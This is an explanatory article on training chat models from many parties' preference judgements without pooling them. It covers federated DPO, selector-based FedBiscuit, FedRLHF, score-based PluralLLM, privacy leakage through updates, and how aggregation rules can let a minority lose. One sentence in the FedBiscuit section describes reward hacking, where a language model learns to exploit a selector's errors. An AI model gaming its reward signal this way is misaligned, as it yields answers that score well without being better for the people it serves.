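# Learning human preferences across many parties without pooling their raw data

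## What learning preferences from many parties involves

Developers train chat assistants in two broad stages. They first train a language model to predict text, using a very large amount of writing. They then adjust the model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This second stage strongly influences how helpful the assistant is, what it refuses, and whose tastes and values its answers reflect. Normally the developer gathers all these judgements in one place and trains on them together.

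Federated preference learning carries out the same second stage without gathering the judgements in one place. Each party, also called a client, keeps its own judgements and does part of the training itself. It sends a coordinator, called the server, only a product of that training, such as a set of changed model parameters. The parties can be hospitals, countries, communities or single users. The approach combines an older technique for learning from comparisons with another for training one model on data that stays with its holders.

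### From a comparison to a trained model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that a person liked better. Labels alone give a model nothing to aim at until someone assumes how they arise, and most work in this field assumes the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden number, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer X to answer Y is

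P(X over Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))] = σ(r(X) − r(Y))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

If X has a reward of 2 and Y a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should pick X. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward of 2 in one hospital's model therefore may not mean the same thing as a reward of 2 in another's.

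A reward model is a network trained to output the reward r. Its loss on one pair is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when r(w) is higher by 1 and 1.31 when r(l) is higher by 1, so training raises r(w) and lowers r(l).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. With no other constraint, the model can drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the rewards are unreliable. RLHF therefore maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023)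 adds that the penalty also preserves variety, because the model might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

RLHF can turn a moderate majority among the labellers into a near-certainty in the model when β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference model, is small. If q(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and r(y) is that answer's reward, the best model under the RLHF objective gives y with a probability proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Suppose X and Y are the only possible answers, the reference model gives them equally often, and X's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the tuned model gives X 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it gives X more than 99.99% of the time.

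Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to drop the separate reward model. Write p(y) for the tuned model's probability of answer y. Turning the formula for the best model around, the reward becomes β log[p(y)/q(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only gaps, so that term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

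loss = −log σ( β log[p(w)/q(w)] − β log[p(l)/q(l)] )

The ratio p(w)/q(w) is how many times more probable the preferred answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and p(l)/q(l) is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Their logarithms, multiplied by β, serve as the two rewards. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's gives the gap, σ turns the gap into a predicted chance that a person prefers w, and −log makes the loss small when that chance is high.

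Before training, p equals q, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, then with β = 0.1 the gap is 0.14, the predicted chance is 53% and the loss is 0.63. Each correction is large while the model ranks the two answers wrongly and shrinks towards zero once the ranking is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

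### One round of federated averaging

Neither RLHF nor DPO strictly needs all the pairs on one machine. The usual way of spreading the training out comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without uploading it. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, reached its conference publication in 2017. It repeats the following round many times:

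1. The server picks some of the parties at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these parties trains the model for some steps on its own data. In preference learning, that means lowering the DPO loss or the reward-model loss on its own pairs.
3. Each party sends back the resulting parameters. Its prompts, answers and labels stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each party by its number of examples, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

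For example, suppose a shared parameter starts the round at 0.50. A party with 300 preference pairs moves it to 0.80, and a party with 100 pairs moves it to 0.40. The new shared value is (300 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.40) / 400 = 0.70. The first party gets three times the weight of the second because it has three times as many pairs, whether they came from one person or fifty.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad network. It seems to work here mainly because the parties' networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average was poor when the two networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Across their experiments, letting parties take many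 local steps before each average also cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) estimate in *Vision Paper* that sending all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter language model would take about 280 gigabytes per party per round. Parties therefore usually train a LoRA adapter, which freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. Only the thin matrices change, so parties need to send only those.

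*OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines these pieces in federated DPO. Each party lowered the DPO loss on its own pairs, and the parties exchanged adapters with 4.2 million parameters, 0.06% of the model's 6.7 billion. All of them used the same reference model, q, which stayed frozen throughout. Because q appears in the loss, parties with different reference models would be working towards different goals even if they agreed about every answer. Jiang and colleagues call this problem reference drift.

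In one test, Ye and colleagues divided about 62,000 preference pairs among five parties and had two of them train in each of 100 rounds. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability with scores up to 10, the starting model averaged 4.05, a model trained on one party's data alone 4.35, and the federated model 4.52. In a second test, on pairs that also covered harmful requests, the starting model refused 16% of harmful questions, a model trained on one party's data 31%, and a model trained with federated averaging 39%. Cooperation helped in both tests, but the researchers had split the first dataset at random, so those five parties had no systematic disagreements that averaging could hide. They named conflicting values among parties as an unsolved problem.

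*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for federated RLHF, in which preferences differ across the parties. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### Phones and hospitals

The word "party" covers two quite different things. One is a personal device, and engineers call learning from such devices the cross-device setting. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the standard survey, describes populations of up to ten billion devices, from which a server might use 50 to 5,000 in each round and need 500 to 10,000 rounds. Any given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out, for instance because the battery runs low or the network fails.

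In the cross-silo setting, the parties are institutions such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. A hospital can sign a contract and receive its own model, which is much harder to arrange with an anonymous phone that connects to the server only once. But a hospital's preference pairs already mix the views of many people, so a method that is fair to the parties can still be unfair to people within them.

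Large deployments have mostly been on devices. Avent and colleagues list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" detector, all of which handle typing or speech rather than tune a chat model on preferences. Training a model with billions of parameters strains a phone's memory, but Ye and colleagues ran their instruction-tuning experiments on one consumer graphics card, which an institution can easily afford.

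Institutions have still been slow to adopt federated learning. Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 researchers, platform developers and users between May and September 2025 for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). Few of them named communication cost, the main focus of the research literature, as a major obstacle. They talked about trust between organizations, the difficulty of persuading others to join, and privacy rules they were unsure how to satisfy.

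### Why parties keep their data, and what that protects

One reason to learn preferences without pooling the raw data is that preference pairs can contain sensitive information. Jiang and colleagues point out that a clinician's rating of answers to a diagnostic question may reveal something about a patient, a lawyer's rating may reflect privileged deliberation, and a citizen's choice between two political answers expresses a political opinion, if only a small one. They also argue that present datasets lean towards English-speaking, Western and high-income annotators, and they suggest that other communities, such as a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh, might contribute if they did not have to surrender their data. This second argument rests on a hope that such communities would join, and letting a clinic keep its data does not give it the staff or hardware to take part.

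The law gives another reason to avoid pooling raw data, though a weaker one than some of the technical papers suggest. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, ruled on comments submitted by shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, which an EU agency had passed to a consultancy under pseudonyms. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) states that personal opinions, as an expression of a person's thinking, are necessarily closely linked to that person. The case arose under the data rules for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* points out that the court reads the concept of personal data the same way under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A label recording which political answer someone preferred looks very much like an opinion in this sense. However, the court added that pseudonymized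 data need not count as personal data for every recipient.

The GDPR also does not simply forbid pooling. AI developers already often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent, although its use for training is disputed. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they write that such rules prohibit training on users' private data without explicit consent. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a ground for AI training. This is not yet law, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. The member states' position also keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A developer may therefore find a lawful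 way to pool preferences, but many parties will still refuse.

Keeping raw data local does not guarantee privacy, because the updates are computed from the data and can sometimes reveal a lot about it. In the first footnote of their paper, McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for each word. A user's update to that model is non-zero only for the words the user typed, so anyone who sees the update can identify those words. Recovering data from a dense network's updates is harder but still possible. The finished model can also leak data, because it may have memorized some of its training examples.

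In *Tech dispatch federated learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and its EU counterpart warn against assuming that the exchanged updates or the resulting model are anonymous, and add that data protection law still applies to the training on each device. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), RTAU, a British government unit on responsible technology, advises combining federated learning with other protections wherever updates might expose identifiable people. The main options are differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result, and secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

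### Two groups and one model

Suppose that the system works as described, no update leaks private data, and 1,000 people have compared the same two answers, X and Y, to the same prompt. Group A has 600 people, of whom 540 (90%) prefer X and 60 prefer Y. Group B has 400 people, of whom 4 (1%) prefer X and 396 prefer Y.

None of the labels are wrong. A reward model trained only on group A would learn a gap of log 9, about 2.2, in favour of X. One trained only on group B would learn a gap of log 99, about 4.6, in favour of Y. The second gap is larger because members of B choose Y more consistently than members of A choose X, and it doesn't measure how much anyone in B would mind getting X.

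With separate models, each group could have the answer that most of its members want. But the parties have agreed to train one shared model, and with a small β that model will give one of the two answers nearly every time, so they need to decide which answer it should favour. Group A can cite its size, and group B can cite its near-unanimity. Someone outside both groups might first ask which group would be worse off with the answer it dislikes.

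## Deciding what each party sends to the server

The server's operator can weigh one group's preferences against another's only if the parties' messages show that the groups disagree. If each party retrains the language model and returns the new parameters, the disagreement is spread across millions of numbers, and averaging them hides most of it. Returning a score for each candidate response makes the disagreement easy to see, but it also reveals the party's opinions, even though the message is much smaller.

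Researchers have tried having each party send one of four things: updates to a language model trained with DPO, updates to a smaller model that picks the better of two answers, updates to a language model trained with a full RLHF loop, or only scores.

### Updates to the language model itself

FedDPO, the federated version of DPO that Ye and colleagues introduced, minimizes a weighted average of the parties' losses:

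F(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ(θ), with wᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

Here θ is the trainable parameters of the shared model, Fᵢ is the average DPO loss on party i's preference pairs, and nᵢ is the number of those pairs. A developer who had pooled all the pairs would minimize the same quantity. If every party took one plain gradient step per round, using all its pairs, averaging the results would reproduce pooled training exactly. In practice the parties take several steps before each average, and during those steps each party's copy of the model moves towards one that suits its own pairs.

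Ye and colleagues chose DPO partly to avoid training a separate reward model and partly because RLHF training is often unstable. Restarting a failed run takes a lot of work when it means coordinating every party again.

Each party returns its trained adapter. The server already holds the adapter it sent out, so it can subtract one from the other to see how the party's pairs changed the model. Training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. With thousands of pairs, these changes overlap and are hard to separate, but with only a handful, the server can come close to reconstructing the pairs themselves. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what federated systems exchange, lists this kind of reconstruction as a main leakage channel for adapter updates.

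*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training of this kind converges even when the parties disagree. The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of F over the whole run. A gradient near zero means that small changes to θ no longer lower the loss. The first part of the bound shrinks as the parties take more steps in total. The second comes from the randomness of training on small batches and shrinks as more parties join each round. The third comes from disagreement and grows with the number of local steps, the differences between the parties' gradients, and the square of the learning rate. With a suitable learning rate, halving the target for the squared gradient takes about four times as many rounds.

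The proof covers a simplified policy, a softmax over fixed features, rather than a transformer. Jiang also gives a lower bound under which no algorithm can remove the penalty from disagreement in the worst case. This is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, where that penalty vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero.

Jiang's experiments used DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and five parties with 120 preference pairs each. With one, three or five parties training in each round, the remaining gap ended at about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.10. Raising the number of local steps from one to three to six lowered the gap from 0.87 to 0.10 to 0.04. At this low learning rate, extra local steps only added more training, so the experiment never reached the point where disagreement makes them harmful. Out-of-date models slowed training, which matters for phones because they connect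 irregularly. By round 80, the gap had fallen to about 0.30 when parties always started from the newest shared model, but only to about 0.70 when their copies could be two rounds old.

Training can converge perfectly and still produce a model that usually gives a minority party the answer it dislikes. In the example of groups A and B, 544 of the 1,000 people prefer X. The average DPO loss is lowest when the model's reward gap is log(544/456), about 0.18 in favour of X. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the converged model gives X 85% of the time, although 99% of group B prefers Y.

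### Whether the parties' reference models drift apart

Ordinary federated learning has no counterpart to reference drift. Writing qᵢ for party i's reference model, Jiang and colleagues define the drift between parties i and j as the difference between the rewards that their two references imply for the same model:

β log[p(y)/qᵢ(y)] − β log[p(y)/qⱼ(y)] = β log[qⱼ(y)/qᵢ(y)]

The trained model p cancels out. Drift depends only on the two references, and it is zero whenever they are the same.

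Suppose that 73% of the people in each of two parties prefer X to Y, which is a reward gap of 1. Party 1's reference model gives X 60% of the time and party 2's gives it 40%. With β = 1, the trained model minimizes party 1's loss by giving X 80% of the time and party 2's loss by giving it 64% of the time. The parties would therefore pull the shared model toward different probabilities even though their preferences are identical.

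Jiang and colleagues also illustrate the danger with two parties that have opposite preferences, where each party's reference already leans towards its favourite answer. The two gradients nearly cancel, and the shared model stalls. A common reference would not prevent this, contrary to the paper's claim. If the model starts at the common reference, both parties' gradients have the same weight and opposite directions, so their average is exactly zero. Two equally large parties with opposite preferences have no shared preference to learn, whatever their references are.

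The paper's experiment is also difficult to interpret. Jiang and colleagues built a language model with 16 million parameters from scratch and trained its adapters on 120 preference pairs. They divided the pairs among five parties, three with mostly chat dialogues and two with mostly Reddit answers. After 50 rounds, training on the pooled pairs had reduced the DPO loss to about 0.42. FedDPO reduced it to about 0.62 when the server replaced every party's reference model with the current shared model every four rounds. Without this synchronization, the loss stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, close to DPO's starting value of 0.69, so the parties had learned almost nothing.

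Drift may not have caused the failure. The description of the unsynchronized arm includes no step that would make the parties' references differ. If the parties all kept the starting model as their reference, there was no drift by the paper's definition, and something else stopped the learning.

Synchronizing also changes what the loss measures. When the shared model becomes the new reference, p equals q and the loss returns to 0.69, however much the model has already learned. Each reset also loosens the penalty, letting the model move further from where it began. A loss of 0.62 with resets therefore can't be compared directly with a loss of 0.69 without them.

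The best result without pooling came from an arm with no synchronization. Its five parties exchanged models with their neighbours in a ring instead of using a server, and each kept its reference frozen from the start. The loss fell to about 0.55. Jiang and colleagues explain that a fixed reference kept each party's goal consistent, but the same reasoning would apply to FedDPO with a frozen reference. In the May experiments, Jiang used a frozen copy of the model as the reference, and FedDPO's loss fell steadily. Ye and colleagues also kept one reference throughout, and their federated model beat local training.

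Reference drift looks like a real hazard that is easy to avoid by sending every party the same frozen reference. It could still matter where hospitals start from models they have already customized, or where the server updates the reference and some phones miss the update.

### A small model that picks the better answer

In FedBis, short for federated binary selector, Wu and colleagues keep the language model on the server and have the parties train only a selector, which reads a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". The selector can be much smaller than the language model it helps tune. Training it also takes fewer resources than training a reward model, which has to process the two answers separately and hold both computations in memory.

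Each party shows the selector each of its preference pairs twice, once in each order, so that the selector cannot do well by favouring the first or second answer. The parties then train the selector by standard federated averaging. Once it is trained, the server takes its own prompts and has the language model write several answers to each. The selector judges every pair of answers to the same prompt, so four answers yield six labelled pairs. The server then runs ordinary DPO on these pairs, with no further help from the parties.

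Parties send only selector parameters, but the server's operator ends up with a working model of their shared preferences. The operator can apply it to any pair of answers, including answers on subjects the parties never meant to judge.

A single selector has two weaknesses. It blends the tastes of parties that disagree, and the language model may learn to exploit its mistakes, producing answers that the selector favours but that are no better. This second problem is called reward hacking. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed FedBiscuit, which trains three or five selectors and groups the parties by taste:

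1. Each selector gets 50 rounds of warm-up training. Random draws decide which parties take part, so the selectors come out slightly different.
2. The server sends all the selectors to all the parties. Each party measures every selector's average loss on some pairs that it kept out of training, and reports the losses.
3. The server assigns each party to the selector with the lowest loss. If too many parties land on one selector, the server moves the surplus to their next-best choices, until the group sizes differ by at most one.
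4. Each group trains its own selector by federated averaging. The server repeats the grouping at regular intervals.
5. When the server makes its artificial pairs, every selector votes on each pair and the majority decides the label. An odd number of selectors rules out ties.

The groups are equal in size because otherwise some selectors might receive hardly any training and still vote. But the server learns from the reported losses which parties have similar tastes, and FedBis does not collect that information.

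#### The summary and question-answering tests

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference pairs from 53 annotators and treating each annotator as a party. They tuned two language models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, and had an automated judge compare 6,553 of each model's summaries with human-written ones. Before tuning, Gemma won 67.3% of the comparisons and LLaMA 76.8%. FedDPO lowered Gemma's win rate to 49.0% and left LLaMA's almost unchanged at 77.0%. The selectors did much better:

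| Model used as selector | One selector (Gemma / LLaMA) | Three selectors (Gemma / LLaMA) | Five selectors (Gemma / LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% / 89.6% | 78.5% / 83.3% | 74.0% / 82.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% / 86.2% | 83.8% / 91.3% | 83.1% / 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% / 91.9% | 81.9% / 90.8% | 79.3% / 90.5% |

One selector beat several in two of the three rows. Wu and colleagues point out that the annotators had met from time to time to agree on what makes a good summary, which left little disagreement for groups to capture. They suggest that FedDPO did poorly because it trained the models on other writers' answers, whereas the artificial pairs consisted of each model's own answers. If they are right, much of the gain came from training on each model's own answers, and less from learning the annotators' tastes. The judge was a model,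 and nobody asked the 53 annotators which summaries they liked.

The second test, on question answering, used 200 simulated parties. Wu and colleagues divided Reddit questions from 18 subject areas unevenly among them and labeled each pair of answers by the number of likes each had received. The parties differed mainly in the subjects they covered, and a party's labels did not express any one person's values. For 805 prompts, a GPT-4 model then compared the tuned models' answers with GPT-4's.

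All the win rates were low. Gemma's rose clearly, from 2.40% (± 0.16) before tuning to 4.58% (± 0.30) with one selector, while three selectors reached 4.14% (± 0.27) at best. LLaMA's rose from 4.80% (± 0.41) to 5.25% (± 0.32) with one selector and 5.63% (± 0.34) with three. Wherever several selectors beat one on this task, the error bars overlap, and even LLaMA's best gain over the untuned model is only about one and a half times the combined error. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that FedBiscuit excels at question answering.

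#### How a large minority loses every vote

Neither test shows what happens when parties really disagree, but a simple example can illustrate how the voting rule would work. Suppose 200 parties train five selectors in groups of 40. Of the 200, 120 like detailed answers and 80 like brief ones, and each group contains only parties with the same preference. Three selectors then favour detail and two favour brevity, so a detailed answer always beats a brief one by three votes to two.

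The 80 parties are 40% of the total and hold 40% of the selectors, yet they decide none of these labels. Every label DPO receives favours detail, so the language model learns no compromise. If the server instead picked one selector at random to label each pair, about two labels in five would favour brevity.

Smaller minorities may not get their own selector. If only 20 parties liked brief answers, the server would fill their group with 20 others, and the selector would train on an even split. Mixed groups can also let a minority win. A view held by 21 of the 40 parties in each of three groups could win the vote with 63 supporters out of 200. Grouping by loss makes this unlikely, although moving parties to equalize group sizes raises the chance somewhat. The winning answer is strictly the one that most selectors favour, although Wu and colleagues describe it as the one that most clients favour.

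### A full RLHF loop at each party

In FedBis the parties judge a fixed set of answers before training begins. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, have them judge the model's behaviour as it changes. The server sends the current language model, or another kind of policy, to every party. Each party lets the model act on its own data and collects feedback on the results. It then computes a reward

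R = R₀ + λH

where R₀ is a built-in reward such as fluency, H is the human feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. The party takes several reinforcement learning steps to raise this reward and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server adds the average change to the shared model. In the version that Fan and colleagues analyse, every party has equal weight, however much data it has.

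The feedback and the rewards never leave the party. Each party can use its own reward function without disclosing it to the server. The parameter changes can still leak information, as in FedDPO, and Fan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy where a party needs a formal guarantee. Each party also has much more local work, since it has to generate answers, have them judged and run an RLHF algorithm. If people give the feedback, they have to do so throughout training, unless a local reward model replaces them.

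Fan and colleagues prove that, on average, the final policy falls short of the best possible one by no more than

(L/μT) × (initial shortfall) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) λH_max

where T is the number of rounds, K the number of parties and H_max the largest value the feedback can take. G and σ limit the size and the noise of the gradients, and L and μ describe the shape of the objective. Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The second shrinks with more parties, and the third with neither.

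The third term weakens the guarantee considerably. L is always at least as large as μ, so the theorem allows a permanent shortfall of at least λH_max, the most that feedback can add to the reward for a single step. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the parties give more weight to human feedback. This is strange for a method meant to learn from feedback, especially since the objective already includes that feedback. The proof also assumes that training cannot get stuck at an inferior solution, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption in reinforcement learning.

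In one experiment, ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens acted as parties. The model predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars, and a set of rules turned the users' past ratings into noisy feedback. Over five rounds, the average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The benefits were uneven, with a correlation between the model's ranking of films and the user's own of 0.61 for one user and 0.06 for another.

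The other experiment tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews, with 50,000 reviews split among five parties. A sentiment classifier replaced the human judges, and each party gave sentiment a different weight relative to fluency, from 0.1 to 0.9. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds. After about 1,500 samples, it exceeded the average reward of a centrally trained model, although Fan and colleagues ran this comparison with only one random seed. Neither experiment used live human feedback. The five review parties also differed only in how much they valued the same two qualities, a much milder conflict than that between groups A and B.

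### Scores in place of parameters

A party could also grade the language model's answers without changing the model itself. Grading thousands of answers during training is too much work for a group of people, so *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a small predictor to do it for them. The predictor is a transformer that takes a few survey questions with a group's answers and predicts how the group would answer a new question. A group can therefore adapt it by supplying examples, much like prompting a chatbot, without changing its parameters.

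The groups train this predictor together by federated averaging. In each round, a group picks some of its own questions as examples and others as targets, then adjusts the predictor to forecast the target answers better. Groups send the predictor's parameters to the server during training, and only scores afterward.

Srewa and colleagues trained on 60% of the groups in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and tested on the other 40%. The federated predictor's alignment score, which compares predicted with actual answers, was about 4% better than a centrally trained predictor's. An index of equality between groups was close to its maximum of 1 for both predictors. That index is not very sensitive, because a typical spread of 10% around the average score still gives 0.99.

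The paper also reports 46% faster convergence, since the federated predictor needed 634 rounds and the central one needed 1,180 passes through the data. But each group made six local passes per round, or about 3,800 in total, so federated training took about three times as many passes as central training. The extra training may also explain some of the federated predictor's better score.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki used the finished predictor to tune a language model, Gemma-2B. They treated each country in the Pew data as a party. The server had the model estimate what share of people would choose each answer to a survey question, then sent the question and the estimate to every country. Each country used its predictor to make its own forecast and returned a score for how well the two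 matched. The server combined the scores into one reward and updated the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *APPA* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with the predictor frozen and the server receiving every group's reward for every item.

One of the matching scores is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other. If a country's predictor gives four options 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, and the language model gives them 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the country returns 0.94.

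The server can recover the predictor's whole forecast from several scores, although a single score seems to reveal very little. Suppose the server sends the same four-option question four times, each time with an estimate that puts 100% on a different option. The four cosine scores are then proportional to the four forecast percentages, and rescaling them to add up to 100% recovers the percentages exactly. This does no harm when the data come from published national surveys, but it would defeat the purpose of keeping data local for a clinic or for one person answering political questions.

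Scores are useful because the server can see each group's score separately. It can then average them, favour the worst-served group or adjust the weights during training. Secure aggregation would hide the individual scores, but the server would then know only their total and could do little except average them.

The scores also depend on the predictor being right. No member of a group reads the language model's answers, so any mistake in the predictor becomes part of the reward. The model in these experiments learned to forecast survey results, which is a different task from writing answers that people in each country would like.

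Yang and colleagues outline, but do not test, a scheme in which each party sends even less. The server would send out several candidate reward functions, and each party would score every candidate by how closely it tracked the party's own outcomes. The server would keep the candidate with the highest total score. With ten candidates, each party would send ten numbers.

### What the messages cost

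LoRA adapters make the parameter-based designs practical by reducing how much each party sends. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 128 times fewer. At four bytes per number, the party sends about half a megabyte for this matrix instead of 67 megabytes.

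A model contains many such matrices, and the total depends on how many get an adapter. Ye and colleagues' 4.2 million numbers come to about 17 megabytes in each direction. Each of their parties would train in 40 of the 100 rounds on average, so it would exchange about 1.3 gigabytes over the run. Yang and colleagues cite about 76 megabytes per round for rank-8 adapters in another system. For a 7-billion-parameter model at rank 16, Jiang and colleagues give both a 2,000-fold reduction, which would leave about 3.5 million numbers, and a count of 168 million numbers, or 670 megabytes. These two figures are inconsistent. An institution could handle even the largest of these transfers, but many phone users could not.

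Adapters also make averaging less exact. The change to the model is the product of the two thin matrices, and averaging each matrix across parties before multiplying generally gives a different result from averaging the products. For example, if each matrix were a single number, one party could have 1 and 1 and another −1 and −1. Both have made the same change, since both products are 1, but averaging the numbers separately gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Starting every party from the same adapter makes such an extreme case unlikely, but smaller errors remain.

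FedBiscuit also requires extra communication, because regrouping sends every selector to every party. With 200 parties and five selectors, that is 1,000 downloads. An ordinary round in the question-answering test needed ten, so one regrouping took as many downloads as 100 rounds of training.

Scores are by far the smallest message. A party that grades 1,000 answers returns about four kilobytes. But the party has to be online every time the server updates the language model, which suits a hospital better than a phone.

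| Design | What leaves the party | What the server's operator can find out | Main burden on the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | A language-model adapter in each round | How the party's pairs changed the model, and sometimes text from those pairs | Training the language model itself |
| FedBis and FedBiscuit | A selector adapter in each round; in FedBiscuit, also a loss for each selector | The parties' common tastes; in FedBiscuit, also which parties are alike | Training a smaller model; in FedBiscuit, also downloading every selector at each regrouping |
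| FedRLHF | Changes to the language model's parameters in each round | How the party's private reward changed the model | Generating answers, collecting feedback and running RLHF |
| Scores from PluralLLM | Predictor parameters during training, then one number per answer | Each group's forecast opinion of each answer | Hundreds of rounds of predictor training, then constant availability |

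## Choosing the rule that combines conflicting preferences

The server applies a rule to combine the parties' messages into one result. Changing that rule can change which answer wins even if nobody's preferences change, as a simple calculation with groups A and B shows.

### The same labels, two different winners

In group A, 90% of the 600 members prefer X to Y, and in group B, 1% of the 400 do. Pooling their labels gives X 54.4% of the votes and a reward about 0.18 higher than Y's, so X wins.

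Now suppose that each group trains its own reward model and the server averages the two gaps, weighting each group by its size. Group A's gap is 2.20 in favour of X and group B's is 4.60 in favour of Y, so the average is

0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60 ≈ −0.52

and Y wins. Tuning on the pooled labels with β = 0.1 produced a model that gives X 85% of the time. Under the same conditions, the averaged gap produces one that gives Y more than 99% of the time.

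X wins again under two other reasonable rules. The first uses the size-weighted median, which the server finds by ordering all 1,000 people by their group's gap and taking the middle person's gap. That person belongs to group A, so the result is 2.20 in favour of X. Under the second rule, the server rescales each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so that neither group gains influence from having larger rewards. Group A then gives X a 1 and Y a 0, group B does the reverse, and the size-weighted averages are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y.

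Averaging the gaps favours Y because the logarithm magnifies differences close to unanimity. If 15 members of group B preferred X, rather than four, group B's gap would shrink to about 3.25 and X would win. Those 11 people would change the outcome while raising the pooled share for X only from 54.4% to 55.5%. If nobody in group B preferred X, no finite gap would fit the labels perfectly, so group B's gap would keep growing as long as training continued. Unless something limits the size of the rewards, a unanimous party of any size can outweigh everyone else.

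Whether Y deserves to win depends on what the gap of 4.60 measures. Every member of group B may have the same rewards and prefer Y strongly enough to pick it 99 times in 100. The gap then reflects strength of preference, and averaging makes sense. Alternatively, 396 members may always pick Y, some of them caring very little, while four always pick X. The gap is then only a headcount on a logarithmic scale. One label per person cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same people several times would help, since people with firm opinions would keep giving the same answer.

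### How long each party trains

In federated averaging, the server averages the parties' model parameters, weighting each party by the size of its dataset. Even with this rule fixed, which preference wins can depend on how many training steps each party takes between averages.

To see why, shrink the shared model to a single number θ, the reward gap in favour of X. The slope of group A's loss is σ(θ) − 0.9, and the slope of group B's is σ(θ) − 0.01. If each group takes one step with learning rate η and the server averages the results by size, the new value is

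θ − η[0.6(σ(θ) − 0.9) + 0.4(σ(θ) − 0.01)] = θ − η[σ(θ) − 0.544]

θ stops changing when σ(θ) = 0.544, or θ ≈ 0.18. One local step per round therefore leads to the pooled answer, and X wins.

If each group trains until its own loss stops falling, group A ends at 2.20 and group B at −4.60, wherever they started. The server averages these to −0.52, and every later round produces the same average, so Y wins.

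Between these extremes, the result shifts gradually from one answer to the other. With a learning rate of 1, the winner changes from X to Y at about 30 local steps per round. Early in a round, both groups move at similar speeds, so group A's larger size gives it more influence on the average. Later, group A has nearly reached its optimum while group B is still far from its own, so group B keeps moving and shifts the average towards Y.

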